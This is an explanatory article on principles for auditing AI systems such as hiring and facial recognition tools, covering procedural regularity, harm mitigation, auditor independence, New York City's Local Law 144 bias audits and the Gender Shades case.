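# Design principles for independent audits of AI systems, and how they conflict

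## What an AI audit is and which principles have been proposed for it

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a structured examination of the system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, with a reported conclusion. Accountancy firms, regulators, university researchers and journalists all do work called auditing on systems that screen job applicants, recognise faces or choose which advertisements people see. Some audits are compulsory. A 2021 New York City law bars employers from using AI in hiring and promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has checked the system for bias within the previous year.

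The usual argument for audits is that people outside a company can rarely see how it built and tested its AI system, so they have to rely on what the company tells them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed giving third-party auditors secure access to private information so they could judge whether a developer's claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness are accurate. No established techniques existed for this at the time. Many more proposals have followed, with little agreement among them. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that cover the parts and people around a model as well as the model itself. Fewer than half (44.8%) used the word "auditor", and most of those did not specify what position, qualifications or skills an auditor should have.

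### The parts of an audit

The example here is a hiring program that scores job applications. A software company sells it, and a supermarket chain uses the scores to decide whom to interview.

The auditor might be a consultancy, a regulator or a university group. The auditee is the organisation whose system or practices the auditor examines. Here it could be the vendor, the supermarket chain or both. The choice matters because the vendor controls how the program scores people, while the chain controls what happens to someone with a low score. The audit criteria are the laws, standards, policies or values against which the auditor judges. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) advise making the criteria narrow. For example, it is better to ask whether an advertising platform violates a particular provision of the US Fair Housing Act than to ask "Is there bias?" For the hiring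 tool, the auditor would pick a particular rule of employment law.

The auditor draws a conclusion from evidence such as past scores, made-up test applications, design records and interviews with staff. The supermarket chain, its insurer, a regulator and the applicants then rely on that conclusion without being able to redo the work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that an audit report should give its scope and exclusions, the auditor's degree of confidence, the conclusions with the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. The company's board would read the full text, and the public, including applicants the tool rejected, would read a summary.

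Definitions differ on whether an audit must be independent. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent, and evidence-based evaluation", but also describes internal audits by a company's own team. Raji and colleagues require only that someone compare performance with expected behaviour. The looser definition is more useful because it allows for different degrees of independence.

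### Evaluations, impact assessments and certificates

If an engineer runs ten thousand old applications through the hiring tool and finds that 40% of the men and 30% of the women reach the interview stage, that is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when someone compares the figures with a criterion, confirms that the tested version is the one the supermarket uses, and reports a conclusion. One criterion long familiar in US employment law is that no group's rate may fall below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The tool would fail this criterion because the women's rate is only 75% of the men's.

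Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction. They use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system or a company, "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, and "assessment" for either or both; an audit is one systematic kind of assessment. *Audit Cards* (2025) likewise treats the evaluation as the test run on the model during the audit. According to *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), ISO, the international standards body, instead speaks of auditing processes and evaluating products. Under that usage, the "bias audit" in the New York law looks more like a product evaluation.

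An impact assessment is more open-ended than an audit. An auditor checks whether the hiring tool meets a stated expectation, while an impact assessor can also ask whether scoring applicants by machine is a good idea and how it affects people who stop applying. Raji and colleagues note that the organisation being assessed usually does the assessment itself, even when it consults outsiders.

An audit can result in a certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify "AI management systems", meaning the policies and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI work. Such a certificate covers how the vendor works, but does not establish that the tool scores women fairly. The European Union's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk and will also require a conformity assessment against the Act's own requirements before these systems go on sale.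 In certain cases, an independent "notified body" carries out the assessment.

### First, second and third parties

Raji and colleagues describe a convention that distinguishes three kinds of audit. In a first-party audit, a company audits its own product. In a second-party audit, a contractual counterparty or someone it hires does the auditing, as when a supermarket chain checks its supplier. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body is engaged for the purpose. ISO's draft revision of its general auditing guideline (ISO, 2025) uses the first two terms similarly.

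Definitions differ when the vendor pays a consultancy to examine the hiring tool. Under the convention above, that is a third-party audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) would call it second-party, because it reserves "third-party" for organisations with no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) would call the consultancy an "external" auditor and reserve "third-party" for auditors the auditee has not hired, such as regulators, non-profits and journalists. Raji and colleagues observe that investigations by journalists and academics do not conventionally count as audits, although they have uncovered some of the worst failures.

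The simplest definition of a third-party audit is one in which the auditor is neither the auditee nor its customer or contractor for the system, with payment treated as a separate matter. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) takes a similar approach, using four grades: self-review, review by a second team under the same management, review by a separate organisation that the auditee pays, and review by an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays and who has enforceable rights of access. Most third-party algorithmic audits today are in the third grade.

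HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA to conduct an audit. According to Raji and colleagues, HireVue controlled the scope and publicized the results through its own public relations channels. They argue that when an auditee chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards, the audit may be functionally indistinguishable from a first-party audit.

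### Testing outputs or examining the organisation

Audits also differ in what the auditor examines. In a narrow audit, the auditor feeds inputs to a system and studies the outputs. For the hiring tool, that could mean submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. This method works well for detecting discrimination, and an outsider can often use it without the vendor's permission. It is less useful for finding the cause, which may be unrepresentative training data or careless testing before release.

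In the broad kind of audit, the auditor examines how the organisation works, such as who approves a release, how staff choose training data and what happens after a complaint. The drug company AstraZeneca underwent such an audit in late 2021, which used the company's own published ethics principles as its criteria. An outside firm did the work and the company's internal audit function coordinated it. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, observed the company for twelve months as it prepared for and went through the audit. The main difficulties were ordinary problems of corporate governance, such as agreeing common standards across a decentralised firm, deciding the audit's scope and measuring actual outcomes. The study covers only one company, and because it examined how the audit went, it cannot show whether the company's AI systems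 did less harm afterwards.

Each kind misses problems that the other can catch. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a part as if it were the whole. For example, an auditor might pass the vendor's version of the hiring tool when the supermarket chain has since raised the cut-off score or added its own filter. The finding would be correct for the vendor's version but misleading about the tool in use. Davis and colleagues found this mistake in the audit literature, where one audit of AI systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, reported only measures of the model. An auditor could also make the opposite mistake by reading excellent policies and never testing a single application.

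### Three older traditions

Modern financial auditing developed because shareholders in large industrial companies could not watch the managers who ran them. In 1844 the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts, and bodies that certified independent accountants followed soon after. AI auditing inherited standard procedures and the use of independent professionals from this tradition. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power criticized financial auditing as a "ritual of verification" that mainly provides comfort.

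Safety auditing goes back to nineteenth-century British factories, where workers organised against the risk of injury and death. A safety auditor compares what a business does with what its own policies and the law require, and tries to find hazards before they cause accidents. Aerospace has had separate audits of how components fit together since the 1960s. Davis and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of such review failing. The company updated the aircraft's control software without adequate review and did not train pilots for the errors it could cause. Two of the aircraft then crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

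In the social sciences, an audit is an experiment in which researchers vary one characteristic of otherwise similar people and record how others treat them. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés under white-sounding or black-sounding names. The résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more calls from employers. The researchers did not ask the employers for permission. The paired applications in the hiring-tool example are the same experiment, except that they test a program instead of an employer.

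Audits in these traditions serve two different purposes. Financial auditors mostly work to reassure investors that they can trust a company's accounts, which the company also wants. The résumé experimenters worked to expose problems. Safety auditors fall somewhere between, since they look for faults but depend on the business to let them in. An audit's purpose affects the auditor's access and independence. An auditor who aims to reassure can expect cooperation and access to records, but has reason to worry about losing the next contract. An auditor who aims to expose problems has no obligation to the company but may get no cooperation from it. Facebook, for example, sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers advertisements.

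Companies can also reassure people with a test method that was designed to expose problems. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, which used a test method from the American Civil Liberties Union to advertise "100%" accuracy across demographic groups. The figure was irrelevant to the legal actions over how the company had collected its images of faces.

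### Three principles, then eight

Mökander and Floridi argued that ethics-based auditing is promising for two reasons: procedural regularity and transparency contribute to good governance, and proactive design helps to identify risks and prevent harm before it occurs. By 2023 the list also included the idea, drawn from the work of Raji and colleagues, that operational independence makes an auditor's judgement more objective and professional. The first and third ideas come most clearly from financial auditing, and the second from safety auditing.

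As principles for designing an audit, they come to this:

- **Procedural regularity:** the auditor follows rules fixed in advance and applies them alike to every auditee, in a way that others can check. Two vendors of hiring tools face the same test.
- **Harm mitigation:** the design of the audit lets people find harm early and then prevent, reduce or repair it. Repair belongs here because better design comes too late for applicants whom the tool has already rejected.
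- **Operational independence:** the auditee cannot steer the auditor's scope, methods, findings or publication. The vendor may correct a factual error but may not strike out a finding.

The arguments for all three went beyond the available evidence. Mökander and Floridi themselves wrote in 2022 that research had not yet established how feasible and effective different auditing procedures are.

Brundage and colleagues focus more narrowly on "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable ones, and on the companies that develop it. A hiring-tool vendor doesn't develop frontier AI, but its program may run on a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues think an audit of such a downstream company is fully credible only if the underlying model or system has been audited too. They propose eight principles, most of which fit under the older three.

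| Principle | What it requires | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of risks | Covering misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social phenomena such as emotional dependence on AI | Harm mitigation |
| Organisational perspective | Examining the company's practices as a whole, beyond single models | Harm mitigation |
| Levels of assurance | Stating how much confidence a conclusion deserves | New |
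| Access | Giving auditors deep but secure access to non-public information | New |
| Continuous monitoring | Watching for changes and withdrawing findings that no longer hold | Harm mitigation |
| Independent experts | Freedom from commercial and political influence, with deep expertise | Operational independence; expertise is new |
| Rigour | A standard, reproducible process, with freedom for auditors to choose methods | Procedural regularity, and in part operational independence |
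| Clarity | Reports with a standard structure, in versions for different readers | Procedural regularity; separate versions are new |

The new principles concern what an auditor can see and how confident readers can be in the result. An independent auditor with a sound procedure can still conclude very little without access to the vendor's records, and readers need to know that. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

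### Why affected people's views are a separate demand

None of the eight principles gives the people affected by a system a settled role in the audit. Brundage and colleagues mention stakeholder processes for developing criteria and list user complaints among an auditor's possible sources, but the structured opportunities to respond to draft findings go to the audited company. Their design also leaves out some wider social changes, such as the gradual loss of skills as people hand analytical work to AI. A report from Singapore does call for communities to have a say on a system's social and cultural effects.

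This demand does not follow from the other three. Procedural regularity governs how auditors apply the criteria, whoever chose them. Harm mitigation depends on someone having decided what counts as harm. Operational independence protects the auditor from the auditee but does not connect the auditor to anyone else. An auditor could satisfy all three for the hiring tool without speaking to a single rejected applicant, and so never learn that the program gives lower scores to people who customarily write modestly about themselves.

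The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a public body with no products of its own to sell, regularly tested facial recognition products for years. It did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019, after an outside audit called Gender Shades had drawn attention to them. According to Raji and colleagues, the institute's test had failed to show that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

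## Procedural regularity: the same rules, fixed in advance and open to checking

Procedural regularity can apply to an AI system's decisions or to the audit that examines them. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) applies it to decisions, and calls for computer systems that can prove they followed "an announced set of rules consistently applied in each case". The hiring tool would meet this standard if it scored every applicant by the same rule and nobody could secretly raise the score of a manager's relative. In an audit, the auditor's own tests and records must meet the same standard.

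Regularity in a tool's decisions does not guarantee regularity in the audit. An auditor could examine a tool that follows its rule perfectly, but pick the months of data that make the vendor look best. Regularity also does not make a rule fair. A tool that deducts ten points from everyone who attended a women's college applies the same rule to every applicant. Kroll and colleagues accept this limit and treat whether a rule is good policy as a separate problem.

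### Proving that a company followed a secret rule

Even if the company published its scoring rule, a rejected applicant could still wonder whether the company had used it in their case. Publishing a rule may also reveal trade secrets or help people game the system, and the records behind a decision often contain private data. Kroll and colleagues therefore proposed a way to prove that a company followed its rule without revealing the rule. Their main example was the US diversity visa lottery, but the method also fits the hiring tool.

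The vendor starts with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. In a simple version, the vendor joins the file containing its scoring rule to a long random number and runs both through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters. It publishes the string somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the rule, and the vendor cannot swap the rule later because it has no practical way to find a different rule that produces the same string. Without the random number, a rival who knew the general form of the rule could hash every possible cut-off score and see which one matched.

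Next, the vendor applies the rule. For each applicant it publishes two more commitments, one to the application and one to the resulting score. Envelope A holds the rule, envelope B the application and envelope C the score.

Finally, the vendor produces a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that lets a checker confirm that applying the rule in A to the application in B gives the score in C, while revealing nothing else. A rejected applicant can therefore check the proof without seeing the rule. Because every proof refers to the same A, applicants can confirm that they all faced the same rule. If one of them sues, a court can order the vendor to open the envelopes. Such proofs can also show some facts about the rule itself, for example that an applicant's score would have been the same if their recorded gender had been different.

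Rules that involve chance need an extra precaution. If the supermarket breaks ties at random, it could keep redrawing until it likes the result. Kroll and colleagues propose that the software compute all its random numbers from one starting value, called a seed, which the company cannot control. The seed could combine a number from a trusted public source with a number the company committed to earlier. Anyone who knows the seed can then rerun the draw and get the same winners.

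A company that publishes only commitments can still cheat by committing to meaningless data or by losing the key. Its failure to open the commitment will be obvious but won't reveal what it was hiding, so a court may have to assume the worst. Zero-knowledge proofs deal with that problem, but they can be slow to compute, and engineers have to design the system for them from the start. The proofs also cover only what happens inside the software, so they will still be valid if the store manager ignores the scores and interviews friends.

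### From decisions to audits

The commitment step carries over to audits with little change. Before the vendor hands over any data, the auditor writes a plan that lists the criteria, the groups to compare, the period to cover, the sampling method and the result that would count as a failure. The auditor publishes the plan, or a commitment to it, so that readers of the final report can check that the auditor answered the original questions. A dated plan also makes "discrimination-hacking" much harder. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) mentions this risk, in which an auditor selects the data or model version that gives the most flattering figures.

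People disagree about how much of the plan the auditee should see. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on its authors' work as auditors in New York, calls for standardised, public criteria, because readers need to know what an auditor tested to interpret the result. Brundage and colleagues want criteria protected against gaming. Volkswagen, for example, designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests. As a compromise, the auditor can publish the standard, such as the four-fifths criterion, and use a commitment to seal the test applications until the test is over. The vendor then knows how the auditor will judge it but cannot tune the tool to the test.

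An auditor could still commit to ten different plans and reveal only the one that turned out well. To prevent this, someone would have to keep a public register of every commitment an auditor makes for a given audit.

Sampling works the same way. If the auditor wants to examine 500 of 10,000 applications, they can commit to a sampling method, then use a random number later released by a public source as the seed. Anyone with the list of applications can redraw the same 500. Drawing lots by hand is less reliable than it seems. The US military draft lottery of 1969 chose people by birthday, and statisticians later showed that the draw had favoured some months over others.

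The auditor also has to record the evidence, so that a second auditor can trace each conclusion back to a document, an interview or a test. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* proposes that the auditee submit documents for each criterion. The auditor forms a preliminary view, asks for more evidence where it is insufficient, and verifies the submissions before reaching a conclusion. The framework lets auditors run the tests themselves or check tests that the auditee has run. Checking the auditee's tests is cheaper for a company with its own audit team, but it makes rubber-stamping easier, so the auditor should state in the audit report which method they used.

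A second auditor who tests the same version of the system with the same data and plan should get the same figures. This is difficult when a system changes often, and some update themselves after every decision, so the auditor needs to record exactly which version they tested and, if possible, keep a copy. Brundage and colleagues recommend automating procedures where feasible so that auditors can repeat them as a system changes. They also want auditors to be free to adjust the scope when new issues emerge, which is sensible because a fixed plan can miss a harm nobody foresaw. Auditors can preserve procedural regularity by logging each change with a date and a reason, and by still reporting the results of the originally planned tests.

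The auditee has a right to correct facts but no say over the conclusions. If the vendor shows that 1,000 of the applications are duplicates, the auditor should remove them and recalculate. If it asks the auditor to describe a large gap between men and women as "broadly in line with the industry", the auditor should refuse. Some requests fall in between, such as a claim that the auditor put certain applicants in the wrong group, which is a factual point that could also reverse the finding. The auditor can ask for evidence, apply the correction the same way to every group, and publish a list of the corrections they accepted.

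### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, the hiring law described earlier, is a useful test of procedural regularity because the city wrote the calculation into its rules and made employers publish the results. The law took effect in July 2023, after the enforcing agency went through two drafts of the rules and two delays.

The main measure is the impact ratio. For tools that select people, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines it as a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 women and 300 men apply to the supermarket, and the tool selects 40 of the women and 90 of the men.

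- Selection rate for women: 40 / 200 = 0.20
- Selection rate for men: 90 / 300 = 0.30
- Impact ratio for women: 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67

The men's ratio is 1 by definition. The women's ratio is below 0.8, so the tool fails the four-fifths criterion. The auditor repeats the calculation for seven categories of race and ethnicity and for each combination of race and sex, which gives 23 ratios in all.

Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This is easy to standardise, but employers seldom use the median as their cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the supermarket interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.04 / 0.16, or 0.25, which the required audit would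 not show.

Even the basic formula produced inconsistent results. Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible because the group in the denominator is supposed to have the highest rate. This generally happened because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison.

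### What the rule leaves open

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. In one of the department's worked examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit" and the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. Under this law, the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool unchanged, though other discrimination laws still apply. The law also requires auditors to examine only race, ethnicity and sex, not age or disability.

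The rule lets auditors leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still give the number of applicants in the category, their selection or scoring rate, and the auditor's reason for the exclusion, so a reader could work out the missing ratio. A reader who looks only at the published ratios could still miss a low one. In another of the department's examples, the only one of the 23 ratios below 0.8 is for Native American women, at 0.789. They are 17 of 2,571 applicants, well under 2%, so an auditor could omit their ratio. The exclusion has a statistical reason, because in a group this small, one more favorable decision would have raised the ratio to about 0.9.

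Auditors and employers also have a lot of freedom over data. The rule normally requires records from actual use of the tool, but several employers can pool their records, and an auditor may use "test data" when there are too few records for a statistically significant result. The auditor also decides how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the law does not stop an auditor from excluding certain periods, provided the auditor discloses the choice. Disclosure helps, but it is weaker than fixing the period in advance, because a reader cannot tell whether the auditor chose the dates before or after seeing the figures.

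Applicants who do not state their race or sex drop out of the calculation. The auditor has to report how many there are, and 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied had some. In several, there were far more of these applicants than applicants with known details. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the highest and lowest selection rates a group could have if all *x* unknown applicants belonged to it:

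selected / (applied + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*)

Suppose another 100 people of unknown sex had applied to the supermarket. If all were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 300, or 0.13. If it selected them all, the rate would be 140 / 300, or 0.47. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.30 gives an impact ratio between 0.44 and 1.56. By this method, 70% of the ratios the researchers could check might have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

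The largest gap is that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the supermarket gives the tool's score and the manager's opinion equal weight, it may not need an audit, while a competitor that uses the same tool but relies on it more heavily could need one.

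### What researchers found when they looked for the audits

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that the students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time had published 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

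These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no public report may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have done the audit and kept it private. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other employers, such as those that hire warehouse workers.

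Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths test, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Employers also have a financial reason to withhold bad results. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $547,500 a year by the researchers' calculation, while a discrimination case can cost much more, and a published low ratio could be used as evidence in one. The researchers could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but that is the most natural explanation.

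The results were less favorable in a later, larger collection, where Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two findings are more compatible than they seem, because a single audit can contain 23 ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to be counted in the 53%. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

The published audits were hard to check. The city keeps no central collection of them, and some employers posted each new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier version. Although the law requires an audit every year, the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Reports on HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses. Pooling data across employers may explain this, and the rule allows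 it, but an applicant to JetBlue could not tell how much the figures reflected JetBlue's own hiring.

### Enforcement and the law's present state

Someone has to check that employers follow the procedure. In New York, this is the job of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which relied on complaints. That was unlikely to work well because applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025.

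The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the department's work in December 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review found enforcement "ineffective", citing problems with how the department handled complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance. RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the department had missed. The department had found one. Both were applying the same law, so the department's reviews failed on repeatability as well as effort.

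The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. The department committed to adopting most of them, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post from DCI Consulting, one of the firms that carry out the bias audits. The law remains in force, and in August Cunningham and Witt (2026) still cited the Comptroller's findings as a sign of how much enforcement was lacking. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert, the law firm WilmerHale tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement across the department's work under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. It is unclear whether much of that effort will go into bias audits.

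### The objection that audits mostly produce comfort

Michael Power's description of financial auditing as a "ritual of verification" is a serious challenge to procedural regularity. People outside an organisation cannot observe what worries them, so an auditor checks something easier to observe, such as paperwork or a standard ratio. Completing the check reassures people even if it could not have found a problem. Outsiders also cannot measure how well the audit worked, so they start to doubt the auditors, and the usual remedy is to audit the auditors. Power called this the "regress of mistrust".

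A fixed procedure can make the problem worse, because an auditor can complete every step without much curiosity about the answer. Some of the New York audits fit this description. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and showed every result in green. One auditor gave "passed" verdicts even when demographic details were missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues could not find a published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

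Defenders of audits can answer that comfort is valuable when it is well founded. The vendor and the applicants have opposing interests, and a predictable procedure gives them a result that both can accept. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* adds that the way out of the regress is to publish the criteria and the results so that outsiders can judge the audit, though it concedes that disclosure is not a complete solution.

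New York's experience gives this reply some support. Researchers could spot impossible ratios and missing data because the law had made employers publish their figures in roughly the same form. But a six-person team needed hundreds of hours to do it, and the agency responsible for checking had missed most of the problems. Brundage and colleagues propose a permanent "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, modelled on the board that oversees financial auditors in the United States. Power could fairly say that this extends the regress, but the new body would still be useful if its staff reran tests instead of only reading about how others had run them.

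The reply holds only for audits that can produce an unfavorable result, and some of New York's audits could not. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. If every group's scores come from the same random distribution, about half of each group will score above the median. With enough applicants, every impact ratio will then be close to 1, even if the tool being audited rejects every woman who applies.

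## Harm mitigation: audits that lead to prevention and repair

Harm mitigation involves foreseeing harm before a company releases a system, detecting harm while the system is in use, and getting that harm repaired. For the hiring tool, an auditor might notice before release that few of the applications in the training data came from women. A year later, the auditor might discover that the tool marks down people with gaps in their work history. To repair that harm, the vendor would correct the scoring and the supermarket would reconsider the people it turned away.

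An audit's findings lead to change only if someone with power over the system acts on them, and the auditor rarely has that power. Even an accurate and thorough audit can therefore do nothing for people the system has harmed, such as rejected applicants.

### Looking for harm before release

Outside audits usually happen after release, when the system may already have hurt people. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) presents an audit to be done before release. It is a first-party audit, carried out by a company's own employees, but an outside auditor with enough access could follow the same steps. The audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection (SMACTR).

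In the scoping stage, auditors read the product plan and look at how similar systems have worked elsewhere. They produce an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which covers effects on people's health, rights, culture and communities. For the hiring tool, they would ask what happened when other employers used such scores. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and marginalised groups to join the ethical review, because developers often cannot see their own assumptions.

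In the mapping stage, the auditors record who is responsible for each part of the system and interview the people who built it. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering in which they list each way the product could fail and what would follow. One of the paper's invented examples is a seemingly harmless photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. By listing its possible failures, the auditors find that it could exclude autistic people and people from cultures with different customs about smiling.

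Artifact collection means gathering the documents that the developers should have written while building the system. These include a datasheet, which describes where the training data came from, and a model card, which describes what the model is for and how well it works for different groups. The auditors use a checklist to find missing documents, and sometimes they can make the developers write them.

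In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the failures they ranked as most important. They might send the hiring tool made-up applications from older women with foreign qualifications, since harm to people with a combination of characteristics may not show up in the averages for women or for older people. They then rate each risk as high, mid or low according to its likelihood and severity.

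During reflection, the auditors and engineers compare the results with the company's stated principles, then write the repair plan together. The auditors also write a summary report and compile a file from which someone could later reconstruct the key decisions. The company may decide to cancel the product. Raji and colleagues think this could happen with their other invented example, a tool that screens reports of child abuse, because an error could separate a family or leave a child in danger.

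The method is sensible, but Raji and colleagues try it only on an imaginary company, so they cannot show that it reduces harm. They acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and they leave open how close the results for different groups must be before a product is acceptable. The company's leaders can still ignore the repair plan.

Outsiders can sometimes look for harm before a system is released, too. In Missouri, legal aid organisations and researchers worked with home care nurses, who filled out assessments for 1,200 patients. This let them estimate how a proposed algorithm for allocating care would affect those patients.

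### What happened when auditors named companies

The best-known evidence that an audit can change a product comes from Gender Shades. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, that guessed whether the person in a photograph was a man or a woman. The photographs showed members of parliament, 44.6% of them women and 46.4% people with darker skin, a much more balanced mix than in the usual collections. All three products made the most errors on women with darker skin.

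Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding products from Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
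| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

IBM released a new version in 66 days, and the other two named companies took about 190 days. Error rates for women with darker skin fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Overall error rates also fell, so the companies narrowed the gap without losing overall accuracy.

The comparison does not prove that naming companies caused them to improve. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving just as quickly from a worse starting point. But the named companies improved most on the group that the audit had highlighted, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates. The audit was probably a cause of the improvement, even if public naming was only part of the reason.

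The repair was also narrow. The companies' systems had become better at guessing gender, but the racial differences that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2019 were in a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. IBM's attempt to diversify its data created a new problem, because it built a collection of faces from photos on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset.

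In June 2020, during racial justice protests in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to police until a federal law regulated it. The protests were the more immediate cause, but campaigners and members of Congress had been citing Gender Shades for some time.

### Which audits lead to change

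Gender Shades is unusual, because only some audits lead to the accountability the auditors want. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reached this conclusion after reviewing 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, along with examples of audits by journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms, consultancies and companies. Academics often measured a problem without demanding that anyone fix it. Among academic audits of products, models and algorithms, 32.5% of abstracts mentioned some form of "bias" and only 14% mentioned "accountability".

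Journalists had the greatest effect. Their investigations contributed to a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using one of its audience tools for housing advertisements. The campaigning legal group Foxglove also helped reverse the use of an algorithm to set British pupils' A-level exam grades, and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

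Birhane and colleagues think audits have more effect when the auditor names a specific target and says what the target should do. They found that an audit's goals, scope and communication mattered more than its timing or whether the auditor was internal or external. HireVue, for example, announced changes after an audit by ORCAA, including an end to facial analysis, but by then a privacy group had filed a formal complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission.

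This evidence is better for generating explanations than for measuring success. The researchers selected the non-academic organisations they studied, and many of these were prominent because of their successes. An academic audit can also take years to have a visible effect. Some audits may make things worse. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) repeats the review's warning about "audit-washing", in which a powerful organisation uses an audit to look accountable without being so.

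*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 algorithms that people had campaigned to abolish, of which organisations had abandoned 24. The researchers chose well-documented cases from a range of fields, so the share abandoned is not a success rate for such campaigns. In a typical campaign, someone discovers the algorithm or its harm, and critics gather evidence and publicise it. They then argue with the owner, who decides whether to repair or abandon the algorithm. A final phase covers what happens after abandonment. Auditing belongs mostly to the evidence-gathering phase, so much of the work comes after the audit.

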